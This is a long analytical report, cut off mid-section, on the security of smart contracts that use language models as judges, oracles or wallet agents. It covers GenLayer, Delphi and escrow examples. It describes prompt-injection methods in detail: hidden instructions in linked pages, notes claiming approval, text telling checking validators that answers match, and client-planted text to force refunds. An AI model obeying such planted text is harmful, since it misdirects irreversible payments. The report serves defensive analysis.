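# Security risks of AI-powered smart contracts: prompt injection, model inversion and credential leakage

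## How a language model becomes part of a smart contract

An AI-powered smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money based on an AI model's answers. Ordinary smart contracts follow fixed rules, such as returning a deposit if a deadline has passed. Some decisions are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a piece of work is good enough to pay for, and developers have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make them. This lets a contract act on ordinary prose, but it also means that anyone who can influence the model, or get hold of the secrets around it, may be able to influence where the money goes.

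### Blockchains, and why models fit them badly

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies, with no single company in charge. Some of these computers, called validators, check each new transaction and vote on its result. Money on a blockchain is held in accounts. Each account has a public address and a signing key, a long secret number, and the network accepts a transfer out of the account only if it is signed with that key. No bank checks the sender's identity, so anyone who has the key can transfer the money.

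A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain, with its own address and balance. Anyone can call it by sending a transaction, and its code determines where the balance goes. Every validator runs the same code on the same data and must arrive at exactly the same balances, because otherwise their copies of the record would differ. A contract therefore cannot look at a web page itself, because two validators that fetch the page a second apart may receive different versions. Contracts that need an outside fact rely on an oracle, a service that looks up the fact and sends it in as a transaction, so that all validators read the same recorded value. An AI oracle delivers a model's judgement in the same way.

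Language models are hard to fit into this machinery because the same question can bring different answers. They usually pick each word with some randomness. Switching the randomness off does not fully solve the problem, because computers round decimals and the order of additions changes the rounding. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders. A model performs billions of additions per word, and a difference in the last digit can change which of two closely ranked words it picks, after which the two texts diverge. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, a disclosure document about one of the networks described below, gives this variation across hardware as a reason AI judgements are hard to verify.

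Anyone can read a public blockchain, including every input users have sent to a contract, so confidential material in a prompt remains public permanently. A password stored in a contract would also be visible. A shop can ask for the money back if its chatbot grants a refund by mistake, but blockchain transfers are usually irreversible, so a contract that pays the wrong person normally cannot recover the money.

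### An escrow contract with a model as judge

Suppose a client agrees to pay a freelancer 1,000 dollars for a 1,500-word product guide. The client puts the money and the brief in an escrow contract, which holds the money until a person or program decides who should get it. The freelancer submits a link to the finished guide and a short note. A language model receives the brief, the note and the guide, and answers yes or no to whether the work meets the brief. If the answer is yes, the contract pays the freelancer. If it is no, the contract keeps the money and the freelancer may try again until the deadline, when the client gets a refund. The model's answer is the only safeguard for the 1,000 dollars, because there is no waiting period and no human approves the payment.

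Developers have uses like this example in mind. GenLayer, a blockchain project built around language models, includes freelance work among its intended uses, and its validators' models would determine whether the deliverable was satisfactory. The escrow's exposure depends a good deal on where the model runs, and there are four main possibilities.

### Validators that query models

GenLayer gives every validator a language model to consult. Its contracts are Python programs that run in GenVM, a virtual machine, which is software that runs other programs in an isolated environment. GenLayer's technical documentation describes two modes in GenVM. Deterministic mode is for code that must give the same result everywhere. This code can read and write the contract's storage and order payments, but it cannot access the internet or a model. To keep results the same, GenVM blocks the processor's native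 decimal arithmetic, so contracts must do these calculations in software. Its random number generator also always starts from the same seed, the word "GenLayer".

Non-deterministic mode has the opposite permissions. Its code runs in a separate instance with its own memory and can fetch web pages and send prompts to a model, but it cannot access the contract's storage or send payments.

The freelancer's submission passes through both modes. It arrives as a signed transaction and waits in a queue until the network picks a validator at random as leader. The leader starts the contract in deterministic mode, where the code reads the brief from storage and checks the deadline. The code then opens a non-deterministic instance, which fetches the guide from the freelancer's link, puts everything into a prompt, sends it to a model and returns the answer to deterministic mode. The other validators test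 the leader's answer, often by giving the same prompt to their own models and comparing results, and then vote. If a majority agrees, the deterministic code treats the leader's answer like any other input and orders the payment. The money is held and transferred by what GenLayer calls a ghost contract, which runs on an underlying chain compatible with Ethereum, the best-known smart contract network. For a limited time before the result becomes final, anyone can appeal to a larger group of validators.

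The separation between modes stops a model from changing the balance directly, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer, because the payment code acts on the single true or false that the model returns. A sample contract in GenLayer's introductory documentation works this way. Its prompt casts the model as a wizard guarding a gold coin, inserts the caller's text, and asks whether to hand over the coin. Each checking validator runs the same prompt with the same text and compares one field of the reply. The sample is for teaching and the coin is imaginary, but the contract would be the same as the undefended escrow if the coin were 1,000 dollars and the caller's text were a freelancer's note.

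Each validator's operator chooses which models to use. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* suggests Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 for accuracy and models such as DeepSeek V3.2 to save money. The validator reaches most of them over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying customer. The operator keeps these keys in a settings file on the validator's machine. A model that runs on the operator's own computer needs no such key. The validators send the brief and the guide to whichever AI companies they use, and the client has no say in which.

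### An AI oracle that settles a market

Delphi, a platform from the company Gensyn, runs the model in an oracle instead of on the validators. It hosts what Gensyn calls information markets, in which people stake money on the answer to a question. Each market is its own smart contract, which holds the stakes and pays those who backed the outcome that an AI model determines to be right. The market's creator picks the model and writes its prompt. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, a guide for the platform's test network, the choice of model sets which of two settlement paths the market uses.

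One path uses a cloud-hosted model; the guide's examples are GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. The model searches the web for evidence itself and returns an outcome. Nobody else can repeat the run and be sure of getting the same output, so traders have to trust the creator and the company that hosts the model.

The other path uses a model that runs inside Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), software that makes a model's output identical, bit for bit, on any supported hardware. The creator looks up the relevant facts by hand, adds them to the prompt and runs the model. REE then produces a receipt that records the model, the full prompt and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can rerun the computation and compare hashes. This is a form of verifiable inference, which provides evidence that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input.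 It does not show whether the facts in the prompt were true.

*Building Delphi* describes a hosted version of REE that Gensyn has since added, in which an outside infrastructure provider runs it for the creator. The filing that Blockworks published goes further and presents settlement as automatic, with the model, prompt, data sources and timing fixed in advance and the oracle delivering its decision when trading closes. Security depends a good deal on whether the creator or software gathers the evidence. A creator who copies a rainfall figure from a weather site will probably notice if the page also contains instructions to an AI, whereas software that copies the whole page will pass those instructions along. However, copying by hand also gives a dishonest creator an easy way to submit false evidence.

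An escrow with an AI oracle would work like a market with two outcomes. The client and freelancer agree on a model and a prompt at the start. After delivery, the oracle's operator runs the model on the guide and sends the yes or no to the contract in a signed transaction, and the contract pays based on that answer. The result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Gensyn reports from its test network that "the cheapest way to get a wrong settlement is a vague prompt", and it now supplies creators with templates for six subject areas, from sports to science. It also made its market contracts impossible to upgrade, so it cannot rewrite a market in its own favour after launch, but it also cannot repair one whose prompt turns out to be ambiguous.

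### A wallet agent whose signature the contract accepts

The simplest arrangement leaves the contract unchanged. The client sets the escrow to pay when a certain account signs a release, and gives that account's key to a wallet agent. This is an AI system outside the blockchain that can propose or sign transactions. The agent opens the freelancer's link, reads the guide and compares it with the brief. If it judges that the guide meets the brief, it signs the release, and the contract checks the signature and pays.

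Validators don't judge the agent's decision. They confirm that the signature is genuine, and it is genuine whether the agent reasoned well or was tricked. The blockchain may not even show that a model was involved. Gensyn notes, for example, that Delphi's contracts treat humans and agents alike. Anyone with a wallet can buy and sell, and Gensyn supplies software that lets an agent find markets and send signed transactions without a person operating it.

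Wallet agents tend to read more than the other systems. A GenLayer contract sends its model one prompt in a fixed format, whereas an agent may also read email, chat messages and search results, and may keep notes from earlier conversations that affect its later actions. Other people can insert text through any of these sources. Freysa and Bankr, both covered later under incidents, are wallet agents.

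### A small model inside the contract

The remaining option is to run the model in the contract itself, so that every validator repeats the whole calculation and nobody has to trust an outside service. GenesisL1, a smaller blockchain, does this with a system named GL1F.

The model has to be small because an Ethereum block can hold only a limited amount of computation. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, with 5 for a multiplication and 3 for an addition. A language model needs roughly one of each per parameter for every token, or word fragment, it produces. A model with 8 billion parameters, modest by current standards, would therefore need about 64 billion gas per token. That is hundreds of times what fits into one block, and it excludes the far larger amount of gas needed to read the parameters from storage. Something like a decision tree, which is a series of comparisons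 between numbers, does fit. If the developer expresses all the numbers as integers, every validator gets the same result because there are no rounding differences.

Such a model cannot read a product guide. The escrow would have to give it measurements, such as the word count, the number of spelling mistakes and the days of delay, and another source would have to supply them accurately. The model only compares integers, so a freelancer cannot sway it with written instructions. But its parameters are public, so the freelancer can copy it, test thousands of variations of the work for free on their own computer and submit one that passes.

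### What is running in late 2026

Users trade on Delphi with real money. Gensyn opened its mainnet, the public network on which tokens have market value, on 22 April 2026 and launched Delphi there, according to Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 ‘델파이’ 운영 개시*. Anyone could trade, but only invited users could create markets at first, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. The Block also reported Gensyn's figure of "millions" in trading volume, but that figure comes from the test network, so it is weak evidence of how much money is at risk. According to the filing at Blockworks, anyone, human or agent, can now create markets, and fees are collected in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar.

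GenLayer's *Networks*, last updated on 11 June 2026, lists two test networks, Bradbury and Asimov, and two environments for developers, but no mainnet. All four give out their tokens for free, so a contract that pays the wrong person there costs nobody any money. An earlier GenLayer roadmap gives the remaining steps as a third test network named Clarke, then final security audits, then mainnet. It gives no date for mainnet, and Clarke was not yet on the June list. Neither page gives usage figures.

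GenLayer writes in its roadmap that some projects already use its Studio in production. Studio, which the company built for developers, is a centralised simulation of the network, so users of those applications get a model's judgement without the independent validators who are supposed to check it.

In July 2026, GenLayer's foundation and 26 companies announced Internet Court, an open standard under which AI agents could make agreements, put money in escrow and take disputes to GenLayer or to two older arbitration systems, Kleros and UMA. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) discloses that a company in the story is a client of a related business, and it gives no count of disputes settled. Another network, Ritual, launched a blockchain for autonomous agents on 26 October 2026, according to a press release, Brave New Coin's *Ritual Launches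 AI-Native Layer 1 for Autonomous Agents* (2026).

Wallet agents need none of this. They work with ordinary contracts on ordinary blockchains, so anyone with a key and a model can set one up with real funds today. This is largely why most evidence of actual losses concerns agents, and why it takes care to apply that evidence to contracts that call a model through validators or an oracle.

### Where the escrow is exposed

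The table marks the escrow's weak points under each arrangement. The client's and the freelancer's own signing keys come on top in every row.

| Where the model runs | Where outside text enters | Where private data might sit | Who holds a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the validators (GenLayer) | The brief, the note, the linked page | Public transactions and contract storage; records at each validator's AI provider | Each validator's operator: API keys and a signing key |
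| In an AI oracle (Delphi) | The prompt, plus web pages the model reads or facts the creator adds | The receipt, which contains the full prompt; records at the cloud provider | The oracle's operator: a signing key and, for a cloud model, an API key |
| In a wallet agent | The brief, the note, the linked page, and any email, chat or search result the agent reads | The agent's memory and logs; records at its AI provider | The agent or its host: the key that releases the money, often API keys too |
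| In the contract (GL1F) | Nowhere as prose; only as numbers | The public parameters, which may carry traces of the training data | Nobody, as far as the model is concerned |

The brief belongs in the second column because the client, like the freelancer, has a motive to cheat. A client could hide a sentence in it telling the model to reject everything, then collect the refund after the deadline. The client would also keep the guide. In the GenLayer version, every validator must be able to open the freelancer's link, so the client can open it too and get the work before the freelancer is paid.

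Repeated attempts help the freelancer. If each doctored submission independently has a 2 percent chance of fooling the model, the probability that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. An ordinary contract does not have this weakness, because it rejects the same input every time.

Prompt injection, which targets the table's second column, uses text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the model. The freelancer would do this by writing in the note that the client has already approved the work and the answer must be yes. An injection is indirect if the text is in other material that the model reads while doing its task, such as white letters on the white background of the linked page.

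Model inversion means reconstructing private inputs or training data from a model's outputs, parameters or internal representations (the numbers it computes between question and answer). For example, if the client tuned the judging model on confidential past contracts, someone might recover passages from them by asking the model enough well-chosen questions. Anyone with a browser can read the brief on a public blockchain, so doing that doesn't require model inversion. Model extraction is also different, because it uses queries to copy a model's parameters or behaviour rather than to recover the data behind it.

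Credential leakage happens when a secret that grants authority reaches someone who should not have it. The secret might be a signing key, an API key, a session token (a temporary pass that keeps a user logged in) or a recovery phrase (a list of words that wallet software can use to rebuild a key). A thief with a validator's API key can make requests that are billed to the operator. A thief with the wallet agent's signing key can release the 1,000 dollars without querying the model.

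## Whether a vote among models resists manipulation

GenLayer's main protection against a fooled model is a vote among validators. An attacker who fools one validator's model must still fool most of the others, and anyone who dislikes the result can ask a larger group to decide again. How much this helps depends on how often a given text fools each model and how often the models fail together.

### The jury argument

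GenLayer names Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, as the basis of its voting system. According to the theorem, if each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a majority is more reliable than any single juror, and adding jurors brings its reliability closer to certainty. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* applies the theorem to prompt injection, arguing that an attacker is less likely to fool three models out of five than one out of one.

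The network normally draws five validators at random for each transaction, according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, though developers can ask for more. One validator, the leader, proposes an answer. The other four check it and submit encrypted votes, so that none can copy another's, then reveal them. Three of the five must accept. If most reject the answer, another validator becomes leader. If the group still can't agree, the transaction ends as "undetermined" and the contract's storage doesn't change.

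According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, an appeal requires a bond. New validators then join the original group and decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a new answer, and the old and new validators vote on it. Each further appeal doubles the group until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. An appellant gets a reward if the appeal succeeds and may lose the bond if it fails.

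### Working the numbers

Suppose the freelancer hides an injection in the guide that fools each model with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least three of five is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or 5.8 percent. For a jury of eleven it is 1.2 percent. (GenLayer gives no exact size for the group after one appeal. It does keep the number odd, and eleven is the first odd number above twice five.)

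| Chance of fooling each model | Five models, independent | Eleven models, independent | Five models, half of cases shared | Eleven models, half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

In the bottom row, the theorem's first condition fails. An injection that fools each model 70 percent of the time wins the vote in a jury of five 84 percent of the time and in a jury of eleven 92 percent of the time, so appeals help the attacker. An honest client who appealed would face worse odds and could also lose the bond.

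The last two columns relax the second condition by assuming that every model gives the same verdict in half of all cases and that the models err independently in the other half. The five-member figure then becomes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5.8, or about 13 percent. The shared half contributes 10 percentage points regardless of the number of validators.

Retries weaken a vote too. If each attempt independently has a 5.8 percent chance of success, twelve attempts give the attacker about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Three attempts give about the same chance against a single model that fails one time in five. The vote therefore forces this attacker to make roughly nine more submissions, a real but modest burden when 1,000 dollars is at stake.

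### Models often make the same mistakes

The best evidence on shared errors in something like an AI oracle comes from a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Kota gave three models 1,189 questions that the American prediction market Kalshi had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. All three read the same search results, up to ten sources per question, and nobody tried to trick the models.

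The best single model answered 82.42 percent of the questions correctly. A majority vote reached 82.93 percent, which is six more questions out of 1,189, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence reached 83.43 percent. Three models of that quality with independent errors should have reached about 91 percent. The votes fell short because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. One question asked whether a budget law would cut at least 800 billion dollars from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three models found estimates adding up to more than that, but they all answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

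Kota measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the models' errors. In the simple calculation above, the share of cases in which the models move together equals the correlation between any two of them, so the assumed one-half was slightly low. With Kota's correlations, the 5.8 percent rises to 13 to 16 percent. However, these correlations are for honest mistakes, and errors caused by attacks may be more or less correlated.

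Tests outside blockchains also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many more models and found that the more accurate ones have more strongly correlated errors. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. Using better models should therefore make a vote more accurate, but it won't necessarily make the models' errors more independent.

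Disagreement among models is still a useful warning sign. Kota's three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88 percent of them. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time. When all three agreed and their average stated confidence was high, they were right 98 percent of the time, and these cases made up 47 percent of the questions. Kota suggests paying out automatically on those and sending the rest to people. That works for accidental errors, but an injection that produces the same wrong answer from all three models could also raise their stated confidence.

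### Votes under deliberate attack

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, directly tested whether voting protects models against prompt injection. The models graded essays, answers and code, and the tests involved no money or blockchain. The strongest attack fooled single models between 42.9 and 73.8 percent of the time. Depending on the attack, the success rate fell to between 15.3 and 26.8 percent against a committee of five models of different designs, and to between 10.2 and 19.3 percent against a committee of seven. Committees of models that shared one design were fooled more often.

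These results are encouraging, but the jury theorem can't explain them. If the strongest attack had kept its single-model success rates and the five models had failed independently, it would have won a majority about 66 percent of the time. The measured figure was 26.8 percent, probably because the attack tuned each text against one model and many of those texts then failed on the others. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, accepts that the weakest model does not meet Condorcet's condition and credits the variety of the committee instead. The 2025 paper names only five models, so its committees of seven must have included repeats or unnamed models. The models it names, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

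An attacker who expects a vote among models would tune the text against several models, or against the most resistant one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a study of agents that browse websites, suggests that tuning against the most resistant model works well. Injections that beat GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also beat the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, while injections that beat weaker models often failed on GPT-5. If a text fooled each of five models independently with probability 0.825, it would win a majority vote 96 percent of the time.

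GenLayer draws validators at random so that attackers cannot know in advance who will judge a transaction, which makes validators harder to bribe. Random selection helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker only needs to know which models are common, and GenLayer's configuration guide recommends a short list. GenLayer also supports filters that rewrite the input differently for each validator, which are discussed later with the other defences.

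### Whether random seeds make votes independent

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), a blog post defending GenLayer's design, argues that even if most validators run the same model, their votes are independent as long as each validator uses a different random seed, the number that starts the model's random choice of words. The post compares this to rolling one die several times. Each roll is a separate event, even if the die is biased.

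The comparison holds only for one fixed text, so it offers little reassurance. If one injection in five fools a model every time, whatever the seed, and the other four never work, the model's average failure rate is 20 percent. Copies of the model will all vote the same way on any given text, so a vote among any number of them also fails 20 percent of the time. The attacker also chooses the text, and can try injections on a private copy of the model until one works on most seeds.

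The post defines p as the probability that a validator agrees with the eventual majority, not that it is right, and acknowledges that the mathematics guarantees agreement rather than truth. To guard against bias that all copies share, it suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor, but it doesn't measure how well this works.

It does give a useful formula for dishonest validators. If a share m of the validators is malicious, the honest ones can still carry a large vote only if (1 − m) × p is at least one half, so p must be at least 1 / (2(1 − m)). With 10 percent malicious validators, p must be about 0.56, and with 30 percent, about 0.71. If p is read as the chance that an honest validator votes correctly, the formula also shows how injection and corruption combine. To win a large vote, an attacker needs half the validators when no injection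 fools the honest models, 37.5 percent when an injection fools 20 percent of them, and about 17 percent when it fools 40 percent.

### When validators' models read the leader's answer

The votes also stop being independent if the other models read the leader's answer. Whether they read it depends on how the developer tells validators to check the leader. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes four methods of checking.

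| Method | What a validator's model reads | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The source material | Code compares the two answers |
| Matching fields or numbers | The source material | Code compares selected fields, or allows a small difference |
| Comparison by a model | The source material, then the leader's answer beside its own | The model |
| Review without a second answer | The source material together with the leader's answer | The model |

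The technical specification confirms the last two rows. In GenVM, GenLayer's comparison template has a slot for the leader's answer, and its review template has a slot for the leader's output. Early library code from GenLayer turns the leader's result into text and passes it straight into these slots.

This opens a second route for injection. A dishonest leader could add a sentence to its answer telling the reader that the two answers are equivalent. An honest leader's model could also be fooled into doing this if the freelancer's page contains an instruction to copy such a sentence into the reply. If the leader's own vote counts, it needs only two of the other four. If the sentence fools each of them with probability 0.2, the chance of success is 18 percent, about three times the chance for an injection that starts with no votes and needs three of five.

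The escrow's developer can prevent this by having the model return only yes or no and having code compare the answers. GenLayer recommends this kind of check for payments. It tells developers never to trust the leader's result, and warns that checking only the answer's format lets the leader decide alone.

Two smaller gaps remain even then. If the code compares only the decision, the contract may still store the leader's unchecked explanation. If a later prompt includes that explanation, any instructions in it reach the next set of models. The client also has an easier goal than the freelancer, because the client gets a refund if nothing happens before the deadline. GenLayer's sample error-handling code makes validators disagree whenever a model fails to produce a usable reply. A client who hid text in the brief that reliably broke the models' output could leave the transaction undetermined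 and collect the refund.

Kota's thesis tested a related design, in which models see each other's reasoning before they vote a second time. Accuracy was 76.11 percent, well below the independent vote. Kota attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers, but the thesis's counts do not support this. Models changed a correct answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a correct one 43 times, a net loss of two, while the gap between the two designs is about 80 questions. When all models agreed before discussion, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the independent design. Something else, perhaps the different prompts, caused most of the drop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that discussion does harm, and it gives no sign that discussion helps.

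### An AI report with a token vote behind it

AI oracles usually ask a single model, so they need some other check. Many prediction markets already let people vote on disputed results. Polymarket, one of the largest, uses UMA, a system in which anyone can propose an outcome and UMA token holders vote if someone challenges it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that nothing checks the vote itself. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about 7 million dollars in trading volume settled as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. The paper proposes a trusted reviewer above the vote, with the power to confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a false outcome.

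Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes a different remedy, in which an AI model would give the first answer and token holders could overturn it only with a large majority. Gensyn supports this proposal with a short mathematical argument.

Let ε be the chance that the AI's report is wrong, and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. One attacker holds some of the votes and all other voters are honest. If the report is right, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn it and needs a share α. If the report is wrong, the attacker only has to stop the honest voters from correcting it. They fall short of α as soon as the attacker holds more than 1 − α. Gensyn scores each case by multiplying its probability by the share of votes that the attacker can do without, and takes the larger score as the system's vulnerability:

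max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}.

Raising α lowers the first term and raises the second, so the best threshold makes them equal. Expanding (1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα gives 1 − ε − α + εα = εα, so α = 1 − ε. The vulnerability at this threshold is ε(1 − ε). If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the best threshold is a 95 percent majority, and the vulnerability is 4.75 percent. With a simple majority, it would be 47.5 percent. These figures multiply a probability by a share of votes, so they are not the probability of a theft.

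*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, published by Chainlink, the company behind a widely used oracle network, reports an error rate above 5 percent. Chainlink's system used GPT-4o, now several generations old, to settle 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket and got 89.3 percent right. It was far more accurate on sports (99.7 percent) than on cryptocurrency (85.0 percent) or politics (84.3 percent), and it did worst on questions about the order and timing of events. All the markets had more than 100,000 dollars in trading volume. Kota notes that such markets are usually well documented and that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have seen in training. An error rate of 10.7 percent gives a best threshold of 89.3 percent and a vulnerability of 9.6 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for Kota's best result. Current models probably do better than both, but the error rate varies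 by subject, so a threshold set for sports would be wrong for politics.

### What planted text does to the formula

Gensyn's result depends on what it calls credible neutrality: the AI's answer must not depend on who has bet on what. Gensyn shows that without this neutrality, the best possible threshold is a simple majority and the worst-case vulnerability is 50 percent. It argues that a model comes close to neutrality if its parameters and prompt are fixed before the market opens.

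A bettor who can plant text where the model will read it breaks this assumption, even though the model still satisfies the formal definition. Under that definition, the answer may depend on the true outcome and on the state of the world, which includes all published evidence, but not directly on the bets. A planted web page counts as part of the state of the world, even though it exists because of a bet. The error rate ε therefore depends on the bets, while the derivation treats it as a fixed number.

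If planted text raises the actual error rate, a threshold chosen for a 5 percent error rate puts the honest voters at a disadvantage. The table gives the vulnerability in that case, with the threshold unchanged.

| Actual chance of a wrong report | 95% needed to overturn | Simple majority needed to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 40% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 100% | 95% | 50% |

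The high threshold is worse than a simple majority once the attacker can make the report wrong more than about 34 percent of the time. The attacker then needs only slightly more than 5 percent of the votes to keep the false result in place. That share is not hard to reach in today's token votes. Gensyn cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found nine accounts control nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes, an average of roughly 5 percent each.

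Gensyn's refinements have the same problem. If a market has several wrong outcomes and the model spreads its mistakes evenly among them, an attacker who must pick one in advance gains less, and Gensyn's formula allows an even higher threshold. But an injection concentrates the mistakes on the outcome the attacker wants. Another refinement sets the threshold from the model's own confidence. If an injection made the model report 99 percent confidence, correcting it would take a 99 percent majority. Gensyn does say that this method fails if bets can influence the confidence score. It leaves manipulation of sources to a later post, so its result covers attackers who buy votes but not yet those who write web pages.

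### Whether more sources dilute a false one

An obvious defense against planted text is to consult many sources. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, offers a proof that this works. The proof assumes that each of n sources j suggests a probability pⱼ for an event, and that the model's final estimate is a weighted average of these. An attacker who controls one source can change only that source's term. Since a probability can move by at most 1, the average moves by at most the source's weight, which is 1/n when the weights are equal.

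If ten news articles each suggest a 5 percent chance that an event occurred, and an attacker rewrites one to suggest certainty, the average rises to 14.5 percent. That increase of 9.5 percentage points is just under the limit of 10. A contract that pays when the average is above 50 percent would still correctly withhold payment. In a close case, however, a small shift is enough to change the result. If each article had suggested 45 percent, the same attack would raise the average to 50.5 percent and wrongly trigger payment.

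The proof assumes that the weights are fixed and the sources are independent. The post notes that this amounts to asking a model about each source separately and averaging the replies, and acknowledges that a model could work differently. Kota's system did, putting up to ten sources into one prompt, and a GenLayer contract or a model with web search may do the same. The weights are then no longer fixed, because the model decides how much each article matters after reading all of them, including any instruction in one article to disregard the others. If the model follows that instruction, the article's weight is 1, and the answer can move all the way from 0 to 1.

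A second theorem in the post does cover a single prompt. It assumes that the model updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and that the attacker can't see the other sources while writing the false one. A false report fits these assumptions because the model can weigh it against the other sources, but an instruction to ignore the evidence does not, because it changes how the model weighs them.

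A developer can make the 1/n limit hold by following the proof literally, calling the model once per source and averaging the results with ordinary code. This requires n times as many calls, and the model can no longer detect when one article contradicts the rest. The method also fails if several sites copy the same false story. One reader objected in the discussion that the number of websites reporting something doesn't make it true. Another argued that if the answer is to use only trusted sources, a contract might as well read them directly, without the model.

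### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, proposes recording the exact model and prompt on the blockchain when a market opens. Traders could inspect both before betting, and nobody could change the rules once money was at stake. Hall accepts that attackers could still plant stories in the news sources the model reads, especially smaller ones, and recommends prompts that draw on several. The danger is real even without AI. Someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to change the result of a bet that relied on it.

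Publishing an oracle's model and prompt helps both honest traders and attackers. A bettor who knows the model and prompt can spend months testing planted text in private. Choosing the model at the last minute would make attacks harder to rehearse, but traders would have to trust whoever made the choice.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* also objects that, because outputs vary between runs, a losing trader could rerun the judgement and get the opposite result. The article cites EigenAI, a system that reportedly produced identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs. EigenAI requires everyone to use the same model of graphics chip, and it replaces the standard mathematical software with versions that always add numbers in the same order. Exact repetition makes disputes easier to settle, but it also helps an attacker, because planted text that works in a private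 test with the same surrounding evidence will work at settlement too. The attacker must still predict what else the model will read that day.

### What verifiable inference proves

Exact re-execution is one of three ways to verify a model's output. The second is a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which anyone can check without repeating the computation. The third is an attestation from an enclave, protected hardware that signs a statement about the code it ran. All three stop an oracle's operator from changing the model's answer or secretly using another model.

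None of them checks whether the input is true. Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will rise above 120 dollars. The creator looks up the price, adds the figure of 107 dollars to the prompt, and the model answers no. If the creator types 127 instead, the model answers yes. Anyone who repeats the computation will get a matching result in either case, because the check only covers whether the model processed its input correctly.

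Verification does not detect prompt injection either. If the input contains a hidden instruction and the model obeys it, the resulting output is still the correct result of the computation, and a valid proof will confirm it. Gensyn's receipts include the full prompt, so an investigator can find the planted sentence afterwards, but the contract may have paid out by then.

TLSNotary, which the Ethereum forum post recommends, can extend the evidence back a step by showing that a certain website really sent a certain text. This would catch a creator who typed the wrong oil price, but not a false statement on the website itself. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris relied on a single airport sensor whose readings contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than 21,000 dollars, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor,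 possibly with a hairdryer. An AI oracle could have fetched that reading from the genuine website, run the agreed model on it and published a valid proof, and the contract would still have paid the same trader.

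## Prompt injection in controlled experiments

The calculations in the previous section took the chance of fooling a model as given. Researchers have measured that chance in several settings, with results ranging from 0 to 100 percent. It depends on the model, the task and the attacker's persistence. Few of the tests used a setup like an escrow contract.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

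Databases can keep commands and data apart. A well-written program sends the command first and a customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. Language models have no such separation. A model receives the developer's question, the freelancer's note and the text of the web page as one long sequence of tokens, and it uses the whole sequence to predict the next token.

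*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's context as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's prompt, d is external data, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of earlier interactions. The model uses all four parts together to assign each possible action a probability P(a | c), and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker adds text to one part of c to make the action they want the most probable.

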